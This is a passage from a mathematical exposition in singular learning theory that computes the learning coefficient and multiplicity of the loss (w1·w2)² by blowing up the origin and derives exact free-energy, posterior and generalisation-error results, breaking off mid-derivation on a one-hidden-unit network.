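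The multiplicity m is the order of a pole here. It differs from the degree of the polynomial, which is 4 for (w1·w2)², and from the order of vanishing, the smallest degree of any term in the expansion of K around a point. The order of vanishing is 4 at the origin and 2 at an axis point, where the expansion starts with a²·w2². Neither number determines m. For example, w1⁴ + w2⁴ and (w1·w2)² both have degree 4, vanish to order 4 at the origin and have λ = 1/2 there, but they have different m. The near-best region of w1⁴ + w2⁴ keeps its shape as ε shrinks and scales as ε^(1/4) in each direction, so its area is a constant times √ε and m is 1, whereas m is 2 for (w1·w2)² at the origin.

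The order of vanishing may still help locate the smallest pair. Lin conjectures that, for a smooth positive prior, the smallest pair in a region always occurs at a point where the order of vanishing is highest. The loss (w1·w2)² fits the conjecture, because the origin has both the highest order and the smallest pair.

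## Checking the result by blowing up the origin

The loss (w1·w2)² is already in normal crossing form, so the monomial rule gives λ and m without a blow-up. A change of variables that brings a function into this form is usually called a *resolution*, and *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets* notes that the identity map is a resolution when the function is already in the form. Blowing up the origin is therefore only a check on (λ, m) = (1/2, 2). The check is still worth doing because most losses are not products of powers and blow-ups are the standard way to bring them into a form where the monomial rule works, and on this loss we can compare every step with a known answer.

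### Replacing a point by its directions

The blow-up of the plane at the origin is the set of pairs made up of a point and a line through the origin that contains it. Every point other than the origin lies on exactly one such line, so it belongs to one pair and nothing changes there. The origin lies on every such line, so it belongs to one pair for each line. These pairs form the exceptional curve, which is a closed loop because a line that turns through 180 degrees comes back to where it started.

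*Classification of Real Hyperplane Singularities by Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Kosta and Windisch, 2024) gives the same construction in algebraic form. Kosta and Windisch pair each point w other than the origin with the ratio (w1 : w2) of its coordinates, then add all the limit points.

The lines w2 = 3·w1 and w2 = −w1 cross at the origin of the plane. In the blow-up, a point moving towards the origin along the first line approaches the point of the exceptional curve for slope 3, while a point moving along the second approaches the point for slope −1. The blow-up therefore separates curves that cross at the origin in different directions.

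The strict transform of an axis (Kosta and Windisch write "proper transform") consists of the axis without the origin, carried over to the blow-up, together with its limit point. For the w1-axis the limit point is the horizontal direction, and for the w2-axis it is the vertical one.

### The two charts

Calculating on the blow-up requires coordinates. Every line through the origin except the vertical one has a slope v = w2/w1, so we can use the slope together with u = w1:

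w1 = u, w2 = u·v.

In the first chart, w1 = u and w2 = uv. The exceptional curve is the line u = 0, and the strict transform of the w1-axis is the line v = 0. The loss becomes K = (u·uv)² = u⁴v².

The substitution also changes areas. A small rectangle with sides du and dv at the point (u, v) becomes a parallelogram in the original plane with sides (du, v·du) and (0, u·dv), and its area is |u|·du·dv. The volume factor |u| is the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant. It is zero on the exceptional curve because the map back to the plane sends that whole curve to one point.

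In the monomial rule, the ratio for a coordinate is its exponent in the volume factor plus one, divided by its exponent in K:

- for u, (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2;
- for v, (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2.

The two ratios agree, so the pair at the point u = v = 0 is (1/2, 2).

The first chart leaves out the vertical direction, where the slope is infinite. A second chart covers it by exchanging the roles of the weights. It sets w1 = p·q and w2 = q, so p = w1/w2. In this chart K = p²·q⁴ and the volume factor is |q|. The exceptional curve is q = 0, with ratio 2/4, and the strict transform of the w2-axis is p = 0, with ratio 1/2.

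### Integrating over both charts

The diagonals divide the box [−1, 1]² into two parts. Where |w2| ≤ |w1|, the slope lies between −1 and 1, so this part is the square [−1, 1]² in the first chart. Its contribution to the zeta function is

∫∫ (u⁴·v²)^z·|u| du dv = ∫ |u|^(4z+1) du · ∫ |v|^(2z) dv = 2/(4z+2) · 2/(2z+1) = 2/(2z+1)².

The region where |w1| ≤ |w2| contributes the same amount through the second chart. The two contributions add up to 4/(2z+1)², which agrees with the direct integral.

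The first chart is also enough to compute the whole integral, because the only part of the plane it misses away from the origin is the w2-axis, which has no area. The slope then runs over |v| ≤ 1/|u|, and the v-integral is 2·|u|^(−2z−1)/(2z+1). The remaining integral, of |u|^(2z), gives the second factor 2/(2z+1). But one factor now comes from slopes near 0 and infinity together, so it is hard to see which point of the blow-up produced which pole. Using two charts, each with bounded coordinates, keeps these contributions separate.

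Slopes also give another way to see the logarithm in the volume. At slope v, the near-best points are those with |u| < ε^(1/4)/√|v|, and they contribute area √ε/|v| per unit of slope. Each halving of the slope therefore adds the same area, as the bands of w1 did in the last section, until the slope reaches √ε, where the box starts to cut the region off.

The wedge between slopes 1/2 and 2 meets the axes only at the origin. After the blow-up, it meets the exceptional curve but neither strict transform, so the ratio 1/2 occurs only once, which agrees with the pair (1/2, 1) found earlier.

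### Reading the pair off the curves

K is zero on three curves in the blow-up, and all three have the ratio 1/2. The multiplicity m is the largest number of such curves that pass through a single point, which Kosta and Windisch write as a maximum over points. The exceptional curve meets the strict transform of the w1-axis at u = v = 0 and the strict transform of the w2-axis at p = q = 0. The two strict transforms never meet, because the axes have different directions at the origin. No point lies on all three curves, so m is 2 rather than 3.

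In two dimensions, m cannot be 3 for any loss, because each curve through a normal crossing is a coordinate axis in suitable local coordinates, and there are only two axes. It can reach 3 with three parameters, as in Kosta and Windisch's example x·y²·z²·(x + y + z), whose pair at the origin is (1/2, 3).

Their general argument also explains the count here. For a loss that is a product of linear functions, they list every intersection of the lines or planes where the factors vanish, and blow up all of them, starting with the smallest. Each intersection produces one curve or surface after the blow-ups, and two of these meet only if one of the original intersections contains the other. Here the intersections are the origin and the two axes. Each axis contains the origin, but neither axis contains the other, so the longest nested chain has two members, the origin and an axis.

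### Points on the axes

A point (a, 0) with a ≠ 0 corresponds to the point u = a, v = 0 of the first chart. Near it, u⁴ is close to a⁴ and the volume factor is close to |a|, so neither approaches zero. The only factor that vanishes there is v², which gives the ratio 1/2 and the pair (1/2, 1). Away from the origin, the blow-up is a smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse, so it preserves both numbers.

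Kosta and Windisch give a shortcut for such points. For a product of linear functions, one can delete every factor that is nonzero at the point and compute the pair from the factors that remain. At (a, 0), only w2² remains.

### Blowing up again

If the pair is a property of K, a second blow-up should not alter it. The natural place to try is the crossing point u = v = 0 of the first chart. Setting u = s and v = s·t gives

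K = s⁴·s²·t² = s⁶·t².

The new step contributes a volume factor |s|, and the old factor |u| also equals |s|, so the total volume factor is s². The ratio is (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2 for s and 1/2 for t. In the other chart, u = s·t and v = s, which gives K = s⁶·t⁴ with volume factor s²·|t|. The ratios are 3/6 for s and 2/4 for t, so both are again 1/2.

The integrals agree too. The first chart's share of the zeta function was 2/(2z+1)². The two new charts split it into

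2/(6z+3) · 2/(2z+1) = (4/3)/(2z+1)² and 2/(6z+3) · 2/(4z+2) = (2/3)/(2z+1)²,

which add up to the same function.

The ratio of the new curve is no coincidence. Suppose that two curves cross, with exponents k1 and k2 in K and h1 and h2 in the volume factor. Blowing up the crossing puts a new curve between them with ratio

(h1 + h2 + 2)/(k1 + k2),

which always lies between the two old ratios (h1 + 1)/k1 and (h2 + 1)/k2. If both are 1/2, so is the new one. The new curve also separates the two old ones, and it crosses each of them once. So after any number of blow-ups at crossing points, the curves over the origin form a chain in which every curve has ratio 1/2 and only neighbours meet. The chain gets longer and m stays at 2.

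Blowing up a point that lies on only one curve does not change λ or m. At (a, 0), with w1 = a + s and w2 = s·t, the loss is (a + s)²·s²·t² and the volume factor is |s|, so the new curve has ratio 2/2 = 1, which is larger than the smallest ratio, 1/2. *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets* describes the same pattern for complex functions in general, where extra blow-ups can add larger ratios but leave the smallest one unchanged.

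Kosta and Windisch explain why blowing up the origin does not change the learning coefficient or the multiplicity. The zeta function is an integral over the original parameters, so its largest pole and the order of that pole do not depend on the choice of resolution.

### Mistakes that give the wrong pair

The most common mistake is to leave out the volume factor. The ratio for u is then (0 + 1)/4, and the pair appears to be (1/4, 1). Repeating the blow-up exposes the error. Without volume factors, the second blow-up gives 1/6 from s⁶, and a third, at s = t = 0, gives 1/8. The learning coefficient of K does not depend on the choice of coordinates, so it cannot fall with each blow-up.

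A subtler version of this mistake keeps the factor |s| from the second blow-up but forgets the |u| from the first, which gives 2/6 = 1/3. Volume factors from successive blow-ups multiply, so the calculation needs all of them.

It is also a mistake to add multiplicities across charts. Each chart has a point with m = 2, but the multiplicity at the origin is 2, not 4, because the charts contribute separate terms to the zeta function, and the sum of two double poles at the same place is a double pole with a larger coefficient. Lin proves that the pair at a point is the smallest pair among the points that lie over it, just as the pair for a region is the smallest among the region's points. Over the origin, the two crossing points have (1/2, 2) and the other points of the exceptional curve have (1/2, 1), so the smallest pair is (1/2, 2).

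A third mistake is to check only one chart. This doesn't affect the result for (w1·w2)², because the loss is symmetric and both charts give the same ratios, but it can for other losses. For w1²·w2⁴, whose pair is (1/4, 1), the first chart gives u⁶·v⁴ with ratios 1/3 and 1/4, and the second gives p²·q⁶ with ratios 1/2 and 1/3. Using only the second chart would give the wrong pair, (1/3, 1).

### Losses that need the blow-up

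The sum w1² + w2², the loss of the regular two-parameter model, is not a power product times a nonzero function near the origin. In the first chart it becomes u²·(1 + v²), and 1 + v² is never zero. The volume factor is |u|, so the only ratio is 2/2 = 1 and the pair is (1, 1). Integrating over the unit disc takes one line more. For fixed v the disc allows |u| up to 1/√(1 + v²), and the zeta function is

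∫ (1 + v²)^z · (1 + v²)^(−z−1)/(z + 1) dv = 1/(z + 1) · ∫ dv/(1 + v²) = π/(z + 1),

with v running over the whole real line. Polar coordinates gave the same result.

The answer for w1² + w2² depends on working with real numbers. Over the complex numbers, 1 + v² is zero at v = i and v = −i, and the zero set of w1² + w2² is two crossing lines, which raises the multiplicity to 2. Kosta and Windisch prove that the learning coefficient and multiplicity are always the same over the real and complex numbers for a product of linear functions with real coefficients, but their theorem doesn't cover a sum of squares.

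They also blow up x² + y² + z², the earlier example of a function whose real and complex thresholds differ. The substitution (x, x·y, x·z) has volume factor x² and turns the function into x²·(1 + y² + z²), so the real pair is (3/2, 1). They give the same pair for the complex case. This appears to be an error, because the complex surface 1 + y² + z² = 0 has the smaller ratio (0 + 1)/1 = 1.

Three lines through the origin are a more instructive case. Take K = (w1·w2·(w1 + w2))². Three lines cannot all be coordinate axes, so this is not in normal crossing form. One blow-up is enough to fix that:

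K = u⁶·v²·(1 + v)², with volume factor |u|.

The exceptional curve has ratio 2/6 = 1/3. The strict transforms cross it at v = 0, at v = −1 and at the vertical direction, and each has ratio 1/2. Only one curve has the smallest ratio, so λ = 1/3 and m = 1. Adding a third line to the cross lowers λ from 1/2 to 1/3 and m from 2 to 1, so the multiplicity is not the number of branches of the zero set.

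With three lines, the near-best points at a fixed slope v satisfy |u|³ < √ε/|v·(1 + v)| and contribute an area of ε^(1/3)/|v·(1 + v)|^(2/3) per unit of slope. The integral over all slopes is finite, and the near-best area of the entire plane is about 15.9·ε^(1/3). With two lines, the area per unit of slope was √ε/|v|, whose integral diverges at v = 0 and at infinity, where the exceptional curve crosses the strict transforms. Restricting the area to the box cuts off the divergence and produces the logarithm.

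Kosta and Windisch give a formula for any number of lines through the origin, each with its own exponent in K. If the largest exponent is at least the sum of the others, λ is 1 divided by the largest exponent. Otherwise λ is 2 divided by the sum of all the exponents. The multiplicity is 2 when the largest exponent equals the sum of the others, and 1 in every other case. (Just above this rule they also express m as the number of elements in a set, which gives 1 and 2 the wrong way round.)

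| Loss | Lines | Ratio of the exceptional curve | Smallest ratio of a line | Pair at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w2² | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | (1/2, 1) |
| (w1·w2)² | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | (1/2, 2) |
| (w1·w2·(w1 + w2))² | 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | (1/3, 1) |
| (w1·w2·(w1 + w2)·(w1 − w2))² | 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | (1/4, 1) |
| w1²·w2²·(w1 + w2)⁴ | 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | (1/4, 2) |

The multiplicity is 2 exactly when the exceptional curve and one of the lines give the same candidate value for the learning coefficient. If all the lines have the same exponent, this happens only when there are two lines. The last row has three lines and still has m = 2, because the largest exponent, 4, equals the sum of the other two, 2 + 2.

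### Algorithms for two-parameter models

The two-variable algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues takes a polynomial with rational coefficients and returns λ at the origin. It uses the Newton polygon where a geometer would use blow-ups, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Draw the polygon and find the point (δ, δ) where the diagonal first meets it. The number δ is called the Newton distance.
2. If the diagonal meets the polygon at a corner or on an unbounded edge, return 1/δ.
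3. If it meets a bounded edge, collect the terms on that edge into a polynomial F(z) in one variable. If no root of F is repeated more than δ times, return 1/δ.
4. Otherwise exactly one root b is repeated more than δ times, and it is rational. Replace w2 by w2 + b·w1^p, where the slope of the edge determines p, and start again. (In some cases the two variables trade places.)

For (w1·w2)², the diagonal meets the polygon at the corner (2, 2), so these rules give 1/2 on the first pass. They also handle the version rotated by 45 degrees, which violates the nondegeneracy condition of the older polygon method. In that version, F(z) = ¼·(1 − z²)² has double roots at 1 and −1. Neither root is repeated more than δ = 2 times, so the rules again give 1/2.

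When the edge has slope −1, as it does here, the test in step 3 checks whether any strict transform has a smaller ratio than the exceptional curve. The exceptional curve has ratio 1/δ, and a real root repeated r times marks a direction where a strict transform with ratio 1/r crosses it. In the rotated example the ratios are equal, which makes m equal to 2. The algorithm returns only λ, so it doesn't distinguish this case from w1⁴ + w2⁴, where λ is also 1/2 but m is 1.

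The loss (w2 − w1²)², which is zero on a parabola, needs step 4. Its polygon has an edge from (0, 2) to (4, 0), and δ is 4/3. On this edge F(z) = (z − 1)² has a double root, and its order, 2, is greater than δ. Replacing w2 by w2 + w1² turns the loss into w2², and the second pass gives a learning coefficient of 1/2.

Varchenko's original method makes the same kind of substitution, but it can run forever. For (w2 − w1·w2 − w1²)², the zero set near the origin is the curve w2 = w1² + w1³ + w1⁴ + ..., and each substitution removes only one term of this infinite series. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove that after a limited number of substitutions the remaining terms no longer matter. The limit depends on the polynomial's degree in each variable, and for this loss it is nine. The algorithm then returns 1/2, which is one divided by the number of times the root is repeated.

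The algorithm works at the origin, but the paper's discussion extends it to other points. The first step is to factor the loss into parts raised to different powers. At a smooth point of the zero set that lies on a part raised to the power k, λ is 1/k. The only part of (w1·w2)² is w1·w2, raised to the power 2, so λ is 1/2 at every point on the axes except the origin. The algorithm itself is needed only at the origin, where it also returns 1/2. The method therefore gives the correct λ on the whole cross but doesn't distinguish the origin from the other points.

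Kosta and Windisch provide a short program in SageMath, a free mathematics system, that computes the learning coefficient and multiplicity for products of linear functions. It computes the ratio for every intersection, then finds the length of the longest nested chain among the intersections with the smallest ratio. For (w1·w2)², the ratios are 2/4 at the origin and 1/2 on each axis, and the longest chain has length 2, so the result is (1/2, 2). On their four-plane example with m = 3, the program took about 24 milliseconds, while a command in the algebra system Macaulay2 that computes only the complex threshold took 4.67 seconds.

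For general polynomials in more than two variables, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no algorithm for λ that avoids resolving the singularities. The complex threshold is easier to compute because it can be read from the largest root of the Bernstein–Sato polynomial, an algebraic invariant that several programs compute. Saito showed that −λ is also a root of this polynomial in the real case, but it need not be the largest, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no way to tell which root it is.

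## From the two numbers to the free energy

Watanabe's expansion gives the free energy F(n) only up to a bounded term. For (w1·w2)² and a uniform prior, the integral Z(n) of exp(−nK) has a closed form, so we can also compute the bounded term and see how much data it takes before the multiplicity makes a noticeable difference.

### The exact integral

The state density of the box [−1, 1]², computed earlier, is v(s) = log(1/s)/√s. Since exp(−nK) depends on the weights only through the loss,

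Z(n) = ∫ e^(−ns)·log(1/s)/√s ds, with s running from 0 to 1.

Substituting u = n·s turns log(1/s) into log n − log u, and the integral splits in two:

Z(n) = (1/√n)·[log n·∫ u^(−1/2)·e^(−u) du − ∫ u^(−1/2)·log u·e^(−u) du], with u running from 0 to n.

If we let u run to infinity instead of stopping at n, the first integral is the gamma function at 1/2, which equals √π. The second is the derivative of the gamma function at 1/2, which equals −√π·(γ + 2·log 2). Here γ ≈ 0.5772 is Euler's constant. The result is

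Z(n) = √(π/n)·(log n + γ + 2·log 2), where γ + 2·log 2 ≈ 1.9635.

Running u past n introduces an error of only about e^(−n)/n². For a check, we can expand the exponential and integrate each power over the box, which gives

Z(n) = 4·(1 − n/9 + n²/50 − n³/294 + ...).

At n = 1 the series adds up to 3.624 and the formula gives 3.480, which is 4 per cent too low. At n = 10 the formula is off by less than one part in a million.

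Taking minus the logarithm,

−log Z(n) = ½·log n − log(log n + 1.96) − ½·log π.

The coefficient 1/2 is λ, and the second term, −log log n, corresponds to m = 2. The bounded remainder consists of the constant ½·log π and a part that decays like 1.96/log n and is still 0.13 at n = 10⁶.

Lin's 2011 slides begin with a close relative of this integral. It is the integral of (1 − x²y²)^(N/2) over the unit square, which comes from a model that mixes a fair coin with a coin of unknown bias. For large N the integrand is close to exp(−N·x²y²/2), so the formula above, with n = N/2 and a quarter of the area, gives

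√(π/8)·N^(−1/2)·(log N + γ + log 2).

The leading term agrees with the slides, but the constant added to log N does not. It should be γ + log 2, about 1.27, while the slides' constant is about 0.52. At N = 20 the exact integral is 0.589. The formula gives 0.598 with γ + log 2 and 0.493 with the slides' constant, so the latter appears to be a mistake.

Few models have a marginal likelihood in closed form. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) derives bounds on the marginal likelihood at finite n for losses in normal crossing form, and one of its examples reduces to the same powers as (w1·w2)².

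### Boxes of other sizes and places

A smaller box around the origin needs no new integral. With w1 = δ·u1 and w2 = δ·u2, the loss becomes δ⁴·(u1·u2)² and the area shrinks by δ². The integral over the box of half-side δ is therefore δ²·Z(δ⁴·n), which equals

√(π/n)·(log n + 4·log δ + 1.96).

The neglected part is now of order e^(−nδ⁴), so the formula holds only when n·δ⁴ is well above 1. For δ = 0.25, n must be well above 256.

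For a box of half-side δ around (a, 0), with δ < a, the integral over w2 is the √(π/n)/w1 found earlier. Integrating over w1 from a−δ to a+δ gives

√(π/n)·log((a+δ)/(a−δ)),

again up to exponentially small terms. Both integrals are √(π/n) times a bracket. At the origin the bracket grows with log n, and on the axis it is a constant.

These formulas agree with a theorem of Larsson's about general analytic losses. When multiplied by √n, the integral near the axis tends to a density of √π/|w1| per unit length along the axis. At the origin the factor is √n/log n instead, and the limit is a point mass of √π. Larsson shows that the density along a zero set diverges like one over the distance to any crossing that raises the multiplicity and leaves λ unchanged. He expects such a density to put infinite mass around the crossing, but says it is not clear how to prove this in general. In this example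 the mass is infinite because the integral of 1/|w1| across w1 = 0 diverges.

### The origin's lead

To compare the origin with an axis point fairly, we use boxes of the same area, with δ = 0.25 for both and the axis box at a = 0.5. The axis bracket is log 3, or 1.10, and the origin bracket is log n − 3.58. The factor √(π/n) cancels, so the difference in free energy is the logarithm of the ratio of the brackets. A uniform prior on [−1, 1]² has density 1/4, which adds log 4 to both free energies and so doesn't change their difference.

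| n | Bracket, origin | Bracket, axis | Origin's lead in free energy | log log n | ½·log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 3.33 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.93 | 3.45 |
| 10⁶ | 10.23 | 1.10 | 2.23 | 2.63 | 6.91 |
| 10⁹ | 17.14 | 1.10 | 2.75 | 3.03 | 10.36 |

The difference in free energy between the two boxes is the logarithm of their posterior odds. If the weights are known to lie in one of them, the odds in favor of the origin box are about 3 to 1 at n = 10³, 9 to 1 at n = 10⁶ and 16 to 1 at n = 10⁹.

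The last column shows how much an extra 1/2 in the learning coefficient would add to the free energy. At n = 10⁶ it would add 6.9, which corresponds to odds of 1,000 to 1, and each further factor of 1,000 in n would add another 3.5. The lead from the multiplicity is log log n, which grows by only about 0.4 between 10⁶ and 10⁹. Squaring the sample size increases it by log 2, or 0.69.

The lead is smaller than log log n in every row, mostly because of the 4·log δ in the origin's bracket. Multiplying δ and a by the same factor s has the same effect on the lead as multiplying n by s⁴. If both boxes and the distance between them were ten times smaller, reaching a lead of 1.1 would take 10⁷ data points rather than 10³.

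*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) writes the free energy as the posterior average of n times the loss, which measures fit, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which measures complexity. At n = 10⁶, fit accounts for about 0.1 of the origin's 2.23-unit advantage and complexity for the remaining 2.13. The posterior in the origin's box stays closer to the uniform prior because the loss is near its minimum over more of the box.

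### One slope behind two weights

In terms of the slope t = w1·w2, the model is an ordinary one-parameter regression with loss t². It is regular, with learning coefficient 1/2 and multiplicity 1, so the log log n term comes from the prior rather than the model.

A uniform prior on the weights is not uniform on the slope. The weights with |t| ≤ s are those with K ≤ s², and their area in [−1, 1]² is V(s²) = 4s·(1 + log(1/s)). Dividing by the total area of 4 gives the prior probability that |t| ≤ s, which is s·(1 + log(1/s)). Its derivative is log(1/s). By symmetry, half of this belongs to t = s and half to t = −s, so the prior density of t is

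p(t) = −½·log|t|, for t between −1 and 1.

The density is 0.35 at t = 0.5, 1.15 at t = 0.1 and 3.45 at t = 0.001, and it goes to infinity as t approaches 0. Near-zero slopes are common because the slope is close to zero whenever either weight is.

With n data points, only slopes up to about 1/√n in size are compatible with a true slope of 0. The marginal likelihood is therefore close to √(π/n) times the prior density of the slope t at t = 1/√n, which is ¼·log n. This matches the leading term of the exact result once we allow for the prior density of 1/4 on the square.

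Under a uniform prior on a box around an axis point, t has a constant density near 0. For a = 0.5 and δ = 0.25, the density is 4.39 for every t between −0.0625 and 0.0625. For a box of the same size around the origin, the density is 33 at t = 0.001, the relevant scale when n = 10⁶, and it keeps rising as t approaches 0.

Suppose a second model fits y = t·x + noise directly, with t uniform between −1 and 1. It contains exactly the same distributions as the two-weight model. When the data show no correlation, the ratio of the marginal likelihoods is (log n + 1.96)/2 in favour of the two-weight model, which is 4.4 at n = 10³ and 7.9 at n = 10⁶. The two-weight model has the higher marginal likelihood, despite its extra weight, only because its prior is concentrated near the true slope.

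### What sampling noise changes

So far we have used n·K in place of the loss on actual data. Real samples contain chance correlations between x and y, and if this noise shifted the two regions' free energies independently, it could outweigh a two-unit difference between them. We can calculate the effect of the noise in this model.

Let x be √2 or −√2 with equal probability, as before, so that the sum of x² is exactly 2n. The total excess loss on the data is then n·t² − t·Σxy. The sum Σxy is a normal random variable with mean 0 and variance 2n, so we can write it as √(2n)·ξ, where ξ has a standard normal distribution. Completing the square gives the likelihood of the weights relative to the truth:

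exp(ξ²/2)·exp(−n·(t − t̂)²), where t̂ = ξ/√(2n).

The number t̂ is the least-squares slope. The noise multiplies the likelihood everywhere by exp(ξ²/2) and moves its peak from 0 to t̂. The factor exp(ξ²/2) can be large, but it cancels when regions are compared because it lowers all their free energies equally, by 2 units when ξ = 2.

Moving the peak makes no difference to the axis box, because the density of t is flat there. In the origin's box, where the density varies with t, the constant 1.96 in the bracket becomes

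c(ξ) = log 2 − E[log((ξ + g)²)],

where E averages over a second standard normal variable g. The value of c is 1.96 at ξ = 0, 1.11 at ξ = 1 and −0.35 at ξ = 2, and its average over data sets is 1.27. At n = 10⁶, the origin's lead over the axis box is 2.23 units when ξ = 0, 2.14 when ξ = 1 and 1.98 when ξ = 2. The average over data sets is about 2.16. The influence of the noise on the lead shrinks like 1/log n.

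The cancellation of the common factor does not depend on the special inputs. Graziani writes out the log-likelihood ratio for any network with Gaussian noise. The ratio depends on the weights only through the function the network computes, which is the same at every best parameter. Graziani also shows that the mean square of the log ratio is K·(2 + K), which gives an explicit constant for the variance bound in Watanabe's theorem. The same identity holds in this regression, and since K is at most 1 on the square, the mean square never exceeds 3K.

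When regions contain different distributions, noise does not cancel. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, analyse models in which several distributions are equally close to the truth. In their example, a rising S-shaped curve and its mirror image fit a symmetric hump equally badly. A given sample will favour one of them, and the gap between their losses on n data points is typically of order √n. The average free energy then contains a term −μ·√n, where μ is a positive constant that depends on the problem. Even with μ = 0.01, this term would lower the average free energy by 10 units at n = 10⁶, several times the origin's lead in the table. The product model has no such term because it has only one best distribution.

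### How the posterior gathers at the origin

In the limit, the posterior for this loss concentrates entirely at the origin, as theory predicts for the most singular points. The exact integrals show how fast. Take the uniform prior on [−1, 1]² and the smaller box in which |w1| and |w2| are both at most 0.1, which holds 1 per cent of the prior. Its share of the posterior, when ξ = 0, is the ratio of two brackets:

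(log n + 4·log 0.1 + 1.96)/(log n + 1.96) = 1 − 9.21/(log n + 1.96).

The formula needs n well above 10⁴. At n = 10⁴ itself, the series gives the integral over the small box.

| n | Posterior share of the box with half-side 0.1 | Half-side of the box that holds half the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 18% | 0.247 |
| 10⁶ | 42% | 0.139 |
| 10⁹ | 59% | 0.059 |
| 10¹² | 69% | 0.025 |

Zwiernik plots the likelihood for the zero set xy = 0 on the same square and remarks that relatively more of the marginal likelihood lies near the singular point. At n = 10⁶, the region near that point with 1 per cent of the prior has 42 per cent of the posterior. Its share then rises slowly, reaching 90 per cent only at about n = 10³⁹.

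The rest of the posterior lies in the four arms along the axes. At a given n, each halving of the box's half-side moves the same fraction of the posterior from the box to the arms, 4·log 2 divided by (log n + 1.96). This is 18 per cent at n = 10⁶ and 9 per cent at n = 10¹². As n grows, more halvings fit in before the box becomes too small for the formula, and each moves a smaller fraction. The last column of the table follows from setting the box's share of the posterior to one half, which gives a half-side of 0.78·n^(−1/8). Shrinking this half-side by a factor of ten takes 10⁸ times as much data.

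If the origin had dominated because of a smaller λ, the posterior would have concentrated there as a power law in n. For the three-line loss (w1·w2·(w1 + w2))², where λ is 1/3 at the origin and 1/2 elsewhere on the lines, the share of the posterior outside a fixed box around the origin falls like n^(−1/6). Increasing n from 10⁶ to 10¹² divides this share by about ten, but for (w1·w2)² it only reduces the share from 58 to 31 per cent.

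Noise usually lowers the origin's share of the posterior a little. At n = 10⁶ the box with half-side 0.1 has 42 per cent of it when ξ = 0, 38 per cent when ξ = 1 and 32 per cent when ξ = 2. The share falls because a chance correlation in the data makes slopes of exactly 0 less likely, and the product w1·w2 is very small near the origin.

### The correction to the generalisation error

The multiplicity also affects how well the model predicts new data. Bayesian prediction averages the model's distribution over the posterior, and the Bayesian generalisation error G(n) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to this average.

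The free energy determines the generalisation error G(n). The probability that the averaged prediction assigns to the next data point is Z(n+1)/Z(n), where Z is now the marginal likelihood of the actual data. Minus the logarithm of this ratio is F(n+1) − F(n). Averaging this difference over data sets, as Nagayasu and Watanabe do, and subtracting the entropy of the noise gives G(n). *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Generalization Error in Multinomial Mixtures* (2022) notes that this relation is useful in practice. The generalisation error depends on the true distribution, which is unknown in practice, while the free energy depends only on the prior, the model and the sample.

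For large n, adding one data point changes ½·log n by about 1/(2n), and it changes log log n by about 1/(n·log n). With the origin inside the region, the average generalisation error is therefore

E[G(n)] ≈ 1/(2n) − 1/(n·log n).

This is a case of the general formula λ/n − (m − 1)/(n·log n), which *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) gives alongside the free energy expansion. With a uniform prior on the axis box from the earlier comparison, the second term is zero and the error is 1/(2n).

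For the product model we can again go beyond the leading terms. The term ξ²/2 has the same average at every n, so it drops out of the difference F(n+1) − F(n). What remains is

n·E[G(n)] ≈ 1/2 − E[1/(log n + c(ξ))],

with the average taken over ξ. The table compares this with the two-term formula.

| n | n·E[G], prior on the square | 1/2 − 1/log n | n·E[G], prior on the axis box |
|---|---|---|---|
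| 10³ | 0.377 | 0.355 | 0.500 |
| 10⁶ | 0.434 | 0.428 | 0.500 |
| 10⁹ | 0.454 | 0.452 | 0.500 |

Many accounts, including *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, give only the leading term λ/n of the prediction error. That is correct in the limit, since the correction is smaller than 1/n by a factor of log n. On this loss, however, λ/n overestimates the error by a third at n = 10³ and by 15 per cent at n = 10⁶. The multiplicity therefore visibly affects prediction at sample sizes where it changes the free energy by only one or two units.

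The gain has the same cause as the lead in free energy. The prior density of t rises towards 0, so it pulls the estimated slope towards 0, which helps only because the true slope is 0. At n = 10⁶, if the least-squares slope is one standard deviation away from 0, the posterior mean of t is about a tenth of a standard deviation closer to 0.

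## Applying the result to statistical models and small neural networks

We chose the inputs of the regression to make its loss exactly (w1·w2)². In most models where two weights determine one quantity, the loss only resembles (w1·w2)² near its zeros. λ and m are still the same as long as the two functions stay within constant factors of each other there.

### The comparison rule

Suppose that, near some point, there are positive constants c1 and c2 with

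c1·(w1·w2)² ≤ K(w) ≤ c2·(w1·w2)².

Then K has the same learning coefficient and multiplicity as (w1·w2)² at that point, by Lin's result on constant multiples from the first section. The volume of K at tolerance ε lies between the volumes of (w1·w2)² at ε/c2 and ε/c1, and rescaling ε changes only the constant factor in the volume's leading term.

Lin also gives a one-sided version, which helps when one bound is easy to find and the other is not. The lower bound on K alone implies that the pair of K is at least as large as that of (w1·w2)². In this ordering, if two pairs have the same learning coefficient, the one with the higher multiplicity is smaller.

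Many models satisfy both bounds automatically. For example, a regular model with one parameter u can be reparametrized by setting u = w1·w2. If the true value of u is 0, the loss as a function of u has a minimum there with positive curvature, so near u = 0 it lies between two multiples of u². *Algebraic Methods for Evaluating Integrals in Bayesian Statistics* (Lin, 2011) calls models built this way regularly parametrized.

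The result also applies to a logistic regression in which a yes-or-no outcome has log-odds w1·w2·x and the true log-odds are 0. If x is √2 or −√2, the loss is log cosh(w1·w2/√2), which lies between 0.23 and 0.25 times (w1·w2)² on the square [−1, 1]². The learning coefficient and multiplicity are therefore (1/2, 2) at the origin and (1/2, 1) elsewhere on the axes, as in the Gaussian regression.

### One hidden unit

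The smallest nonlinear network has one hidden unit and computes a·tanh(b·x), where a and b are its two weights. Suppose that the true output is 0 and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. Then

K(a, b) = ½·a²·E[tanh²(b·x)].

For positive arguments, tanh is concave and lies below the identity. So for |b| ≤ 1, the size of tanh(b·x) is at least |b|·tanh|x| and at most |b·x|. Squaring and averaging gives

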